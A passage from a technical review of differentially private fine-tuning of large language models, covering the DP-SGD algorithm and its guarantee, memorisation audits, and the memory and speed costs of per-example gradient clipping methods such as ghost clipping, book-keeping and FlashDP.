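# Differentially private fine-tuning of large language models: its cost, its need for model access and the difficulty of changing the data

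## How private fine-tuning works and what is held against it

To fine-tune a language model, a developer takes one that has learned general language from a very large body of text (its pretraining) and trains it further on a smaller collection from one domain, such as hospital notes, customer emails or contracts. The model gets better at that domain's tasks, and its weights, the numbers that determine its output, come to depend on the records in the collection. Differentially private fine-tuning mathematically limits how much the finished model can reveal about any one record. The standard algorithm is DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent). *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) gave it the form that developers still use.

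Critics regularly raise three objections to using DP-SGD on large language models: it requires a lot of computing resources for models this large, it cannot run on a model that customers reach only through an API (the interface for sending text to a provider and getting text back), and it makes records hard to add, replace or remove once the model is trained. Wu, Panda and colleagues (2023) set out all three in *Privacy-Preserving In-Context Learning for Large Language Models*. Each objection stems from how the algorithm works, and the algorithm exists because ordinary fine-tuning leaks information about the training data.

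### Why fine-tuned models leak

Training adjusts a language model's weights so that it gives higher probability to the text in its training set. The model can predict ordinary sentences mostly from general knowledge of grammar and subject matter. No general rule predicts the digits of a particular phone number, so training can raise their probability only by storing them, in effect, in the weights. Someone who later types the words that preceded the number may get the number back.

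Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured how often this happens. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in a fine-tuning set of about 83,000 examples, repeating each value between one and fifty times, and trained four small open-weight models (whose weights anyone can download). They then gave each trained model the text that preceded a planted value and checked whether the value appeared in the continuation. Without any privacy protection, they recovered the following shares of the planted values:

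| Model | Seen once | 5 times | 10 times | 20 times | 50 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 0% | 16.4% | 64.4% | 94.7% | 100% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.8% | 46.9% | 88.1% | 94.0% | 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0% | 0% | 1.1% | 7.7% | 61.7% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.3% | 45.8% |

In these runs, the models rarely reproduced a value they had seen only once, but that depended on the training settings. In a second set of runs, with settings chosen for each model's task performance, Gemma-3-1B reproduced 30% of such values, with wide variation between runs. The fine-tuning task also taught the models to return personal details on request, which probably made extraction easier than it would be from a model that summarises, for example.

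With DP-SGD at a privacy setting of ε = 5, none of the four models reproduced a planted value in 9,600 attempts. Drawing ten random samples per value also recovered none. DP-SGD lowered accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 79% to 47% for LLaMA-3.2-1B and from 75% to 58% for Gemma-3-1B. Those runs used the same learning rate and batch size with and without privacy, which isolates the effect of DP-SGD but puts the private run at a disadvantage. With settings chosen for each model, Gemma-3-1B scored 72% at the same ε, but LLaMA-3.2-1B stayed at 47%.

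Repetition only partly explains which strings a fine-tuned model reproduces. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) examines names that occur only in the inputs of training examples and never in the target answers. In 26,306 German hospital discharge summaries, the number of times a name occurred explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often a fine-tuned Llama model produced it. This is compatible with the audit, which measured something different. Noor and colleagues raised the frequency of the same fifty values step by step, and extraction climbed from 0 to 98%, so repetition clearly matters for a given string. Szep and colleagues compared different names in different contexts, and many of the matches they counted were not due to fine-tuning, since the model produced 9,638 matching names before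 it and 11,754 after. Neither result suggests that removing duplicates would be enough to make a fine-tuned model safe.

### The guarantee

Differential privacy (DP) compares two runs of the same training procedure. One run uses a dataset D. The other uses a neighbouring dataset D′, which is identical except that it has one record more or one record fewer. Training involves chance, so each dataset leads to a probability distribution over possible finished models. A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every set S of possible outcomes,

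Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

An attacker starts with some odds that Anna's record was in the training set. If we ignore δ, studying the finished model can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. For ε = 1 the factor is 2.7, which can raise a probability of 50% to 73%. For ε = 8 it is 2,981, which can raise 50% to 99.97% and 1% to about 97%.

In theory, then, ε = 8 is a weak limit. Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues (2023), in *How to DP-fy ML*, a practical guide from Google, note that deep learning practitioners usually accept values up to 10, while values for simple database statistics typically stay below 1. The argument for tolerating such high values is that the formula covers the worst case. Abadi and colleagues allow for an attacker who knows the training procedure, holds the weights and may even control all the other records. Real attackers mostly have less knowledge and access.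 Noor and colleagues, who had only the models' answers, extracted nothing at ε = 8 either.

The δ term allows for failure of the privacy guarantee. In the worst case, a procedure could expose each record outright with probability δ, so the expected number of exposures among n records would be δn. Ponomareva and colleagues therefore repeat the usual advice to keep δ far below 1/n. The audit used a δ of 10⁻⁵ on some 83,000 examples, which gives a δn of about 0.8. This is looser than the advice, although the Gaussian noise in DP-SGD does not fail in this catastrophic way.

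A privacy guarantee requires a choice of what counts as a record. Example-level privacy protects one training example, while user-level privacy protects everything one person contributed. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this choice the *unit of privacy*, meaning the definition of neighbouring datasets behind a guarantee. The choice matters a great deal for people with more than one example in the data. If a person has k examples, an example-level guarantee of (ε, δ) weakens for that person to (kε, k·e^(kε)·δ). Ponomareva and colleagues work out a case with k = 20, ε = 2 and an extremely small δ of 10⁻²⁴, which gives a user-level guarantee of ε = 40 and δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁶.

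Under the same conversion, the audit's settings of ε = 5 and δ = 10⁻⁵ push the δ term above 1 at the third copy of a value, at which point the guarantee excludes nothing. Yet the models reproduced none of the values that occurred fifty times. This is encouraging, but it applies only to the attacks that Noor and colleagues tried and does not follow from the theorem.

What follows relies mainly on three properties of the definition. The first is composition, the rule for adding up losses. If two procedures use the same records, their ε values add, and so do their δ values. The privacy budget is the maximum total allowed across all such uses. Training takes thousands of steps, so plain addition would exceed any sensible budget. For example, 10,000 steps at ε = 0.01 each would total ε = 100. Sharper theorems account for losses at separate steps partly cancelling, and give a total that grows roughly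 with the square root of the number of steps.

Under the post-processing property, anything computed from a differentially private output keeps the same privacy guarantee, as long as the computation doesn't go back to the data. The owner of a privately trained model can therefore use it to answer any number of questions, or publish its weights, without weakening the guarantee.

When each step of a procedure uses only a random fraction q of the records, any one record was most likely left out of that step. This uncertainty reduces the step's ε to roughly q(e^ε − 1), an effect called amplification by subsampling. With q = 1%, an ε of 1 falls to about 0.017.

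### One step of DP-SGD

The loss measures a model's error, and its gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, that gives the direction in which the error rises fastest. Each step of ordinary training moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction. *Efficient DP-SGD for LLMs with Randomized Clipping* (Ullah, Aketi and colleagues, 2026) describes DP-SGD as the same procedure, except that it clips the gradient of each example and adds noise to the gradient of the batch. One step of the algorithm of Abadi and colleagues runs as follows.

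1. Draw a random batch by including each of the N records independently with probability q = L/N, where L is the expected batch size.
2. Compute the per-example gradient gᵢ for every example in the batch separately.
3. Clip each one: replace gᵢ by gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C). Here ‖gᵢ‖ is the gradient's length and C the clipping threshold. Shorter gradients stay as they are, and longer ones shrink to length C.
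4. Add up the clipped gradients.
5. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
6. Divide by L and move the weights against the result, by an amount that the learning rate sets.
7. Enter the step in the privacy account.

A model with two weights is enough to show the effect. Let both weights equal 1, and let C = 1, σ = 1, L = 4 and the learning rate be 0.1. The draw produces four records. The last one contains something unusual, so its gradient is very long.

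| Record | Gradient | Length | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.3, 0.4) | 0.5 | (0.3, 0.4) |
| 2 | (−0.6, 0.8) | 1 | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| 3 | (0, −0.5) | 0.5 | (0, −0.5) |
| 4 | (6, 8) | 10 | (0.6, 0.8) |

The clipped gradients sum to (0.3, 1.5). Suppose the two noise draws are 0.5 and −0.7. The noisy sum is then (0.8, 0.8). Dividing this by four gives (0.2, 0.2), and the weights move from (1, 1) to (0.98, 0.98).

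An onlooker who knew the other three records could learn little from this update about whether record 4 took part. Without record 4, the clipped sum would have been (−0.3, 0.7), and the noise would have had to be (1.1, 0.1) instead of (0.5, −0.7) to produce the same update. Under the Gaussian distribution, the update is e^0.24, or about 1.27, times as likely with record 4 as without it, which is faint evidence that record 4 was there. Without clipping, the same noise would have left a ratio of more than 10²⁰ to 1, and the update would have revealed that record 4 took part. Clipping ensures that no record can shift the sum by more than C, and the noise is large enough to make a shift of that size hard to detect.

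Clipping without noise gives no such protection. When Noor and colleagues tested clipping alone, LLaMA-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B still reproduced every value that occurred fifty times. Gemma-3-1B reproduced 83% of these values, compared with 62% without clipping.

The toy example also shows why a model learns less from each step of private training. The raw gradients sum to (5.7, 8.7), which points in a rather different direction from the clipped sum, and the noise is more than half as long as the clipped sum. In a larger batch, the gradients add up while the noise stays the same size, so the noise is smaller relative to the sum.

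The last item in the list, the accounting, combines thousands of these small likelihood ratios into one ε for the whole run. Abadi and colleagues introduced the moments accountant, which tracks the distribution of the privacy losses and not just their upper limit. For 10,000 steps with q = 1%, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵, it gives ε ≈ 1.26, while the best earlier general composition theorem gives 9.34. Later accountants give even tighter bounds. Ponomareva and colleagues calculate that training on a million records in batches of 5,000, with σ = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, gives ε = 0.59 for one pass over the data and 4.62 for a hundred passes. In practice, developers usually fix ε, δ and the number of steps, then solve for the noise.

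### What the guarantee covers

DP-SGD during fine-tuning protects only the records in the fine-tuning set. Text from pretraining stays as exposed as it was, and fine-tuning can even lead the model to reproduce it. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) shows that ChatGPT produced pieces of *New York Times* articles after fine-tuning through its public API. The model had memorised these passages in earlier training, and they were not in the fine-tuning data, so adding noise to the fine-tuning gradients gives them no formal protection.

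Conversely, differentially private pretraining protects only the pretraining data. VaultGemma-1B was pretrained from scratch with differential privacy, but after ordinary fine-tuning it still reproduced 46% of the values that Noor and colleagues had planted fifty times.

Differential privacy limits what an output reveals about the records behind it, but it doesn't keep those records secret from the company that runs the model. A provider could run DP-SGD correctly on a customer's uploaded files while its staff read every one. Ponomareva and colleagues rely mainly on access controls and collecting less data to address that risk, and see differential privacy as most useful when applied to the model's final weights and predictions. *DP-SelFT* (2026), a proposal for private fine-tuning, assumes the strict case in which sensitive data must not leave the owner's machines. That rules out both an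 API's fine-tuning service and prompts that contain the raw records, whatever ε the provider might offer. Conversely, a hospital that fine-tunes an open-weight model on its own servers without DP-SGD keeps its notes from the provider, but anyone who can query the fine-tuned model may still extract them.

### The three objections

Wu and colleagues raised their objections when they proposed an alternative, private in-context learning, which places examples in the prompt and adds noise to the answers without changing the model's weights. Each objection opens with a short claim about private training, followed by reasons. The arguments appear below as premises and conclusions, with one unstated premise added.

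The argument from cost:

1. DP-SGD needs training settings radically different from the usual ones, and the search for them can take hundreds of trials.
2. DP-SGD clips per-example gradients. Holding these in memory can raise memory use by an order of magnitude, and it slows training down.
3. Cheaper methods of tuning, clipping and fine-tuning exist, but the engineering and optimisation problems remain a subject of research.
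4. Therefore private training makes training harder, and it becomes less practical as models grow.

The argument from access:

1. Whoever runs DP-SGD must control the training loop, since clipping and noise come in between the gradients and the update. (This premise is the unstated one.)
2. Developers who build on cloud-hosted models cannot implement the algorithm there.
3. Organisations that use closed models, whose weights stay with the provider, cannot reach those weights and may never be able to.
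4. Therefore private training is incompatible with models that customers know only as black boxes.

The argument from data editing:

1. Private training produces a single model that is "inextricably tied to each datapoint" in its training set.
2. The right to be forgotten in the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, would require retraining the entire model to delete one record's influence.
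3. Retraining a model with billions of parameters is impractical, if not impossible.
4. Therefore private training does not allow flexible editing of the data.

Wu and colleagues point out that, by contrast, deleting a person's data under their own method only requires removing that person's examples from the database that supplies the prompts.

Ma and Rajtmajer (2026) still use the first two arguments in *Private Seeds, Public LLMs* to motivate a method for generating synthetic text. They write that private fine-tuning cannot be applied directly to advanced models such as GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because these are accessible only through APIs, and that it requires substantial computation for open models such as Phi-4 and Llama 3.3.

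*Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026) reports that training the three-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-3B on pairs of preferred and rejected answers took six times as long with DP-SGD as without it. The paper also describes per-example clipping as incompatible with the common frameworks that split a large model's gradients across many processors. After one pass over the data at ε = 16, the privately trained model had learned little about the preferences. Its loss on test examples was 0.688, compared with 0.693 for a model that has learned nothing about them.

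## Why clipping each example's gradient costs memory and time

The argument that differentially private fine-tuning takes too much memory and time rests largely on one step of DP-SGD, the clipping of each example's gradient. The algorithm needs the length of each gradient before it adds the gradients together, but ordinary training never produces them separately. The obvious implementation computes and stores them all, which takes a great deal of memory. Since 2020, researchers have found several ways to get the lengths without storing the gradients. Some of these methods give exactly the same updates as the algorithm of Abadi and colleagues, while others save more by changing the clipping rule.

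### What ordinary training never stores

A language model reads text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and most of its weights are in linear layers. For each token, a linear layer takes a list of d numbers and multiplies it by a d × p weight matrix W to get a list of p numbers. For an example with T tokens, the inputs form a T × d matrix A, and the outputs are AW.

Training on a batch starts with a forward pass, which runs the examples through the layers and computes the loss. The backward pass then goes through the layers in reverse. At each layer, it computes a T × p matrix G for each example, which shows how the loss would change with each output. The example's gradient for that layer is AᵀG, a matrix of the same size as W.

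Ordinary training needs only the sum of these gradients over the batch. If we stack all the examples' A matrices into one tall matrix and their G matrices into another, a single matrix multiplication gives that sum. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FlashDP*, point out that standard software such as PyTorch works this way and never computes a separate gradient for each example. The layer therefore needs memory for only one gradient, whatever the batch size.

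The sum is no use for clipping. In the toy example of the previous section, the raw gradients added up to (5.7, 8.7), and nobody could tell from those two numbers that record 4 had contributed (6, 8). DP-SGD also clips by the length of the whole gradient, across all layers. The scaling factor for example i,

cᵢ = min(1, C / ‖gᵢ‖),

is therefore unknown until the backward pass has gone through the entire model.

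The obvious way to clip gradients is to compute every gᵢ and keep it until its length is known, but this takes a lot of memory. A model with 7 billion parameters, at 2 bytes each, has a gradient of 14 GB. A batch of 32 examples then needs 448 GB for gradients alone, while the A100, the Nvidia processor used in several experiments below, has 40 or 80 GB of memory. For GPT-2, a much smaller model, Li, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) calculate in *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* that the gradients of ten examples take up about 1.5 GB in the embedding layer alone, which holds a row of weights for each token in the vocabulary. DP-SGD also works best with large batches, which need even more memory.

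### Finding the lengths without keeping the gradients

The simplest way to save memory is microbatching, which splits the batch into small pieces. The software computes and clips the gradients of one piece, adds them to a running total and discards them before starting on the next. With one example per piece, the 7-billion-parameter model needs 28 GB for gradients, 14 for the total and 14 for the current example. Microbatching is slower because graphics processors (GPUs) are efficient only when they process a lot of data in parallel. Li and colleagues also doubted that it would be enough as models grew, since even a few copies of a very large gradient may not fit in memory.

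In *JAX-Privacy*, McKenna, Andrew and colleagues (2026) nevertheless chose microbatching for Google's library of private training tools, which runs on the JAX framework. The library processes the examples within each piece of a batch in parallel and the pieces one after another. Developers set the size of the pieces, so they can make each one as large as memory allows.

Fast gradient clipping, which Jaewoo Lee and Daniel Kifer introduced in 2020, takes advantage of the fact that clipping needs only the length of each gradient. The squared length of a whole gradient is the sum of the squared lengths of its parts, so the software can deal with one layer at a time:

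1. Run a backward pass. At each layer, compute the per-example gradients, record their squared lengths and discard them.
2. Add up the squared lengths for each example and work out its factor cᵢ.
3. Multiply each example's loss by cᵢ, treated as a fixed number, and run a second backward pass on the total.

The gradient of the weighted loss Σ cᵢLᵢ is Σ cᵢgᵢ, the sum of the clipped gradients. In the toy example, the factors are 1, 1, 1 and 0.1, so the weighted loss is L₁ + L₂ + L₃ + 0.1·L₄ and its gradient is (0.3, 1.5), the same clipped sum as before. The second pass is ordinary training on this weighted loss, so it doesn't compute a separate gradient for each example. Memory for per-example gradients falls from the batch size times the size of the whole model to the batch size times the size of its largest layer.

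Li and colleagues found that this was still too much for language models because of their large embedding layers. Their own method, ghost clipping, gets the length of a layer's gradient without ever forming the gradient. Let aₜ and gₜ be the rows of A and G that belong to token t. The product AᵀG is then a sum with one term per token, Σₜ aₜgₜᵀ. The squared length of a sum is the sum of the inner products of all pairs of terms, and the inner product of aₛgₛᵀ and aₜgₜᵀ is (aₛ · aₜ)(gₛ · gₜ). Hence

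‖AᵀG‖² = Σₛ Σₜ (aₛ · aₜ)(gₛ · gₜ).

The dot products aₛ · aₜ and gₛ · gₜ are the entries of AAᵀ and GGᵀ, respectively. Both matrices are T × T, however large the layer is. The software multiplies them entry by entry and adds up the results.

For example, take two tokens with a₁ = (1, 2), a₂ = (0, 1), g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (1, 1). The gradient AᵀG has the rows (1, 0) and (3, 1), so its squared length is 1 + 0 + 9 + 1 = 11. The other method uses AAᵀ, with rows (5, 2) and (2, 1), and GGᵀ, with rows (1, 1) and (1, 2). Multiplying these entry by entry and adding the products also gives 5 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 11.

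For a single token, the formula simplifies to ‖a‖²‖g‖², a shortcut that Ian Goodfellow described in 2015. In GPT-2's embedding layer, one example's gradient has 38.6 million entries, while the two small matrices together have 2.1 million for an input of 1,024 tokens, the longest GPT-2 accepts.

Ghost clipping still needs the second backward pass. By a rough count, ordinary training does one matrix multiplication per linear layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass, one to carry the error back to the previous layer and one to form the gradient. A second full backward pass raises the total from three to five, plus the work of finding the length of each example's gradient.

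Book-keeping avoids the repetition by keeping the G matrices from the first backward pass. Once the factors are known, it multiplies each example's G by cᵢ and forms the clipped sum Σ cᵢAᵢᵀGᵢ directly, which brings the count back to three. *Differentially Private Optimization on Large Model at Small Cost* (2022), which introduced the method, gives its theoretical running time on GPT-2 as 0.61 times that of the most efficient earlier private implementation, close to the three-fifths the rough count suggests. In practice, book-keeping trained GPT-2 at 83% of the speed of ordinary training and used less than 1% more memory.

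Microbatching, fast gradient clipping, ghost clipping and book-keeping all compute the same clipped sum as the naive method, apart from rounding. They therefore don't change the privacy analysis, the noise or the model's expected accuracy.

### Long contexts

With ghost clipping, the memory needed for each example depends on the length of the text instead of the size of the layer. The two T × T matrices hold 2T² numbers per example, while the gradient they replace holds p × d. For a layer with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, the gradient has 16.8 million entries. The two matrices reach that size at T = 4,096/√2, or about 2,900 tokens. For longer texts, ghost clipping needs more memory than storing the layer's gradient.

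The table shows how many numbers, in millions, are stored for one example in a layer of this size. The last column is for a randomised method from 2026, described below, in its usual setting.

| Tokens in the example | Layer's gradient | Ghost clipping | Randomised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 16.8 | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| 2,896 | 16.8 | 16.8 | 0.22 |
| 4,096 | 16.8 | 33.6 | 0.26 |
| 32,768 | 16.8 | 2,147 | 1.2 |
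| 131,072 | 16.8 | 34,360 | 4.3 |

At 2 bytes per number, the last entry for ghost clipping comes to 69 GB for one example in one layer. Computing time becomes a problem at shorter lengths, because forming AAᵀ and GGᵀ for the same layer takes more arithmetic than forming the gradient once the example is longer than 2,048 tokens. This hardly mattered when Li and colleagues published their method, because fine-tuning examples, as they noted, usually ran to a few hundred tokens. Ullah and colleagues point out that the largest models now accept on the order of 100,000 tokens, partly so that they can work as agents.

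Software can limit the extra memory by using whichever method needs less for each layer, which is called mixed ghost clipping. The memory per example then stops growing at p × d. Ullah and colleagues still regard this as prohibitive for large models, but their concern needs some qualification. For the 4,096 × 4,096 layer, a batch of 32 needs about 1.1 GB at 2 bytes per number, and the software can free that memory before it moves on to the next layer. Long examples also increase the memory that ordinary training needs, because A and G grow with every token. At 4,096 tokens, the per-example gradient is half as large as A and G together, and at 32,768 tokens it is a sixteenth. Pure ghost clipping therefore loses its advantage at long contexts, but with the mixed method the extra memory relative to ordinary training is greatest at a few thousand tokens and then declines.

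### Shared weights

Squared gradient lengths add up across layers only if no two layers share weights. Li and colleagues state this condition, but many GPT-style models don't meet it. These models use one matrix both to turn input tokens into lists of numbers and to turn the final lists into predictions about the next token. This practice, called weight tying, saves memory. *Is Weight Tying Still Beneficial for Decoder-Only LLMs in Private Settings* (El Mais, Chehab and colleagues, 2026) examines how it affects ghost clipping.

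The shared matrix receives one gradient from its use at the input and another from its use at the output. The true squared length of their sum is

‖g_in + g_out‖² = ‖g_in‖² + ‖g_out‖² + 2⟨g_in, g_out⟩.

Standard ghost clipping leaves out the last term. If the two gradients point in similar directions, it underestimates the length of their sum and clips too little. For example, if both gradients equal the same vector of length 3, their sum has length 6, but the formula gives 4.24. With C = 1, the clipped gradient then has length 1.41, which exceeds the limit of 1 assumed in the privacy analysis. The error can't exceed a factor of √2, because ‖g_in + g_out‖² is never more than twice ‖g_in‖² + ‖g_out‖². A developer could therefore restore the guarantee by using √2 times as much noise, which would reduce accuracy somewhat.

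El Mais and colleagues computed the missing term exactly, but their implementation took 877 minutes to train DistilGPT2, a model with 82 million parameters, compared with 110 minutes using stored per-example gradients. They write that they know of no way to get the term without forming the gradients.

The algebra behind ghost clipping does seem to provide a way to compute the inner product of the input and output gradients without forming either one. The input gradient is XᵀG, where row s of X marks the token at position s. The output gradient is SᵀH, where S holds the prediction errors and H holds the model's final hidden vectors. Their inner product is Σₛ Σₜ (xₛ · sₜ)(gₛ · hₜ), which again requires only two T × T matrices. The software would have to keep some numbers from the start of the backward pass until its end.

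The other solution is to give the model two separate matrices, which adds 38.6 million parameters to GPT-2. El Mais and colleagues found that this also improved accuracy under DP-SGD. GPT-2's accuracy at ε = 3 rose from 78.4% to 81.5% on SST-2, a set of film reviews labelled as positive or negative. Without privacy, the tied and untied versions scored the same. They tested only GPT-2 and a smaller related model, so the gain may not carry over to current models, but the missing term affects any model that shares weights in this way.

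### Changing the clipping rule

Standard DP-SGD can't clip until the backward pass ends, because it scales each example's whole gradient by one factor. Per-layer clipping gives each layer its own threshold, so the software can clip and sum a layer's per-example gradients as soon as the backward pass has computed them. This takes only one backward pass, and the per-example gradients don't have to be kept afterwards. *Exploring the Limits of Differentially Private Deep Learning with Group-wise Clipping* (2022) studies the general form, in which a group may be one layer or several.

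Per-layer clipping gives a different update from standard DP-SGD. Suppose the toy model's two weights were in separate layers. DP-SGD with C = 1 scales the gradient (6, 8) down to (0.6, 0.8), which keeps its direction. Per-layer clipping with a threshold of 0.71 for each layer turns it into (0.71, 0.71). Both methods limit the gradient's length to about 1, but per-layer clipping changes its direction by giving the smaller component relatively more weight.

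The privacy guarantee holds as long as the noise is scaled to the layers' combined thresholds. With L layers and a threshold of C/√L for each, no example can shift the whole sum by more than C, so the usual noise is enough. If each layer had a threshold of C instead, an example could shift the sum by up to C√L, and the noise would have to be √L times as large.

Experiments can test whether the altered direction harms the model. Wang and colleagues cite earlier studies that found per-layer clipping about as accurate as clipping the whole gradient. Wu and colleagues compare results for RoBERTa-large, a language model with a few hundred million parameters, fine-tuned on SST-2 at ε = 3. They list 94.2% accuracy for group-wise clipping and 93.0% for the ghost-clipping experiments of Li and colleagues. The two sets of experiments may have differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show that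 group-wise clipping is better, but it gives no sign of a large loss in accuracy.

FlashDP, by Wang and colleagues, builds on per-layer clipping and focuses on how data moves inside a GPU. A GPU has a large main memory and a much smaller, faster memory next to its processing units. The naive method writes per-example gradients to the main memory, then reads them back separately to measure them, clip them and add noise. Ghost clipping and book-keeping avoid most of this traffic but repeat some of the arithmetic. With FlashDP, the GPU cuts A and G into blocks that fit into the fast memory and computes a block of each per-example gradient there. It adds up the squared lengths of the blocks, then clips the gradients, adds the noise and writes only the finished result to the main memory.

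Ideally, one GPU program would do all of this. But no block can be clipped until the lengths of all the blocks are known, and Wang and colleagues found Nvidia's tools for making blocks wait for one another impractical here. Their code therefore splits the work into several programs and launches them one after another for each example in the batch. They describe a single "fused" operation, but they measured the speed of this split version.

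DP-SGD-RC, the randomised method of Ullah and colleagues, changes the rule in another way. It keeps one threshold for the whole gradient but estimates the length instead of computing it. The software draws a random matrix P with p rows and k columns, whose entries have mean 0 and variance 1/k, and computes

n̂ = ‖Aᵀ(GP)‖².

On average, n̂ equals ‖AᵀG‖². Because the software multiplies by P first, it handles matrices with only k columns, which are small when k = 32. Memory use grows in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square.

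The estimate is sometimes too low, and the software then clips too little. With k = 32, the standard error of the squared length can reach 25%, when all the rows of the gradient are multiples of one another. Ullah and colleagues had to develop a new privacy analysis that assumes the least favourable gradient and averages over the possible errors. This analysis requires a slightly higher noise multiplier, which rose from 4.07 to 4.35, or about 7%, in one setting with ε = 0.7. The method still has a full (ε, δ) guarantee, but a developer can't calculate it with a standard DP-SGD accountant.

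### Measured costs

Li and colleagues tested ghost clipping on inputs of 100 tokens. It used about a third as much memory as Opacus, a PyTorch library that stored per-example gradients at the time, and only slightly more than ordinary training. With GPT-2-large on a 24 GB GPU, Opacus could not process even one example at a time. Ghost clipping could, and it processed about 10% more examples per second than fast gradient clipping.

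El Mais and colleagues found a similar gap in 2026. They trained GPT-2 with separate input and output matrices on examples of up to 128 tokens, using an A100 with 40 GB. Peak memory was 5.5 GB without privacy, 19.0 GB with stored per-example gradients and 6.8 GB with ghost clipping. The two private versions reached the same accuracy.

Wang and colleagues ran their tests with 1,024-token examples on an A100 GPU with 80 GB of memory. The figures below are multiples of those for ordinary training on the same hardware.

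| Method | Memory, GPT-2-large, batch of 2 | Speed | Memory, GPT-2-small, batch of 8 | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opacus | 1.23 | 0.56 | 1.20 | 0.69 |
| Ghost clipping | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.51 |
| Book-keeping | 1.23 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| FlashDP | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.72 |

Storing the gradients takes up a much smaller share of memory here than in the experiments with short texts. An example's gradient is the same size whether the example has 100 tokens or 1,000, but the other data that training keeps in memory grows with the text and makes up most of the total when examples are long. Opacus still ran out of memory with GPT-2-large at a batch size of four, which ordinary training could handle.

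Wang and colleagues ran every private method with per-layer clipping, so the table doesn't include results for ghost clipping or book-keeping in their original form. This may partly explain why book-keeping reached only 54% to 70% of ordinary speed in these tests, compared with the 83% its inventors reported. FlashDP's figures also come from its own developers. In their largest test, they pretrained the 13-billion-parameter Llama-13B on four A100s with examples of 2,048 tokens, and FlashDP reached 90% of the speed of ordinary training.

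McKenna and colleagues compared software frameworks as well as private and ordinary training. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on dummy data with a consumer GPU, an RTX 3060 with 12 GB. For each combination, they recorded the best speed over a range of batch sizes, in examples per second:

| Parameters | Plain JAX | JAX-Privacy | Plain PyTorch | Opacus |
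|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 million | 2,691 | 1,826 | 1,683 | 1,084 |
| About 10 million | 489 | 367 | 312 | 201 |
| About 100 million | 60.2 | 37.2 | 37.5 | no result |

JAX-Privacy ran at 62% to 75% of the speed of plain JAX, and Opacus ran at 64% of the speed of plain PyTorch. Private training in JAX was about as fast as ordinary training in PyTorch, so the choice of framework affected speed as much as privacy did. The slowdown also depended on the type of network. JAX-Privacy ran image networks at 41% to 50% of ordinary speed, and state space models, another type of network for sequences, at 80% to 100%.

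These models are far smaller than the ones companies fine-tune. McKenna and colleagues report that Google has used the library to fine-tune models with several billion parameters on thousands of machines, but they give no speeds for those runs. Clipping can therefore work across many machines, which suggests that the incompatibility described in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* comes from the common frameworks.

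Ullah and colleagues compared DP-SGD-RC with fast gradient clipping by fine-tuning Llama 3.2 1B on examples of 4,096 tokens. DP-SGD-RC reduced peak memory by 39% for the model's largest linear layers, which have 8,192 × 2,048 weights. It reduced the extra memory needed to find the gradients' lengths by 99%, but A and G, which any method has to hold, took up most of the remaining memory. For smaller layers, the saving in peak memory was as little as 15%. These figures are for single layers, and the saving for the whole model could be quite different.

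Estimating the gradients' lengths hardly changed accuracy. On HotpotQA, a question-answering test, 61.31% of answers were exact at ε = 2 with estimated lengths and 61.35% with exact lengths. In sorting BBC news articles by topic, the randomised method scored 95.6% and the exact one 94.1% at the same ε. At ε = 0.7, the basic estimator scored 64% and exact clipping 67%, but results varied by five to seven points between runs, too much to tell which is better.

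### An order of magnitude?

For the naive method, a simple calculation supports Wu and colleagues' warning of an order-of-magnitude increase in memory. At 2 bytes per number, a 7-billion-parameter model needs 14 GB for its weights, 14 GB for the summed gradient and 28 GB for the two running averages kept by Adam, the usual optimiser. Storing per-example gradients for a batch of 32 adds 448 GB, which raises the total ninefold, from 56 GB to 504 GB. The ratio is lower in practice because training also stores the data passed between layers. In the experiments above, which used much smaller models and mostly smaller batches, training with stored gradients took between 1.2 and 3.7 times the memory of ordinary training.

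The warning was already out of date in 2023 as a claim about DP-SGD in general. Wu and colleagues cite the paper that introduced book-keeping as their source for the increase. That paper reports that existing private implementations needed 2 to 1,000 times the time and memory of ordinary training, but it also presents a method that avoids nearly all of the extra memory. In the tests above, ghost clipping, book-keeping and FlashDP used between 0.9 and 1.3 times the memory of ordinary training.

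The slowdown is more persistent. Private training with the better methods mostly ran at between half and nine-tenths of the ordinary speed, so a job that takes ten hours without privacy would take between eleven and twenty. Qwen2.5-3B trained six times slower in the preference-training experiment, so developers who use less suitable software can evidently still face much longer training times.

Some engineering problems also remain. McKenna and colleagues decided against ghost clipping because it needs special code for each type of layer, usually takes two backward passes and is hard to check. Mistakes in such code are difficult to notice. An ordinary bug tends to make training fail, but a bug that weakens clipping or noise breaks the privacy guarantee and raises accuracy, because the model learns more from the data.

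## Large batches, random sampling and repeated tuning runs

Even if clipping added no computation, private training would be more demanding than ordinary training. The noise makes large batches necessary, and the privacy accounting assumes a way of drawing batches that many data pipelines don't use. Developers also have to find suitable settings, and every trial run on the private data reveals a little more about it.

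### Noise in billions of dimensions

DP-SGD adds noise with a standard deviation of σC to every coordinate, so for a model with d weights the noise vector has a length of about σC√d. The sum of B clipped gradients has a length of at most BC, and it reaches that length only if they all point the same way.

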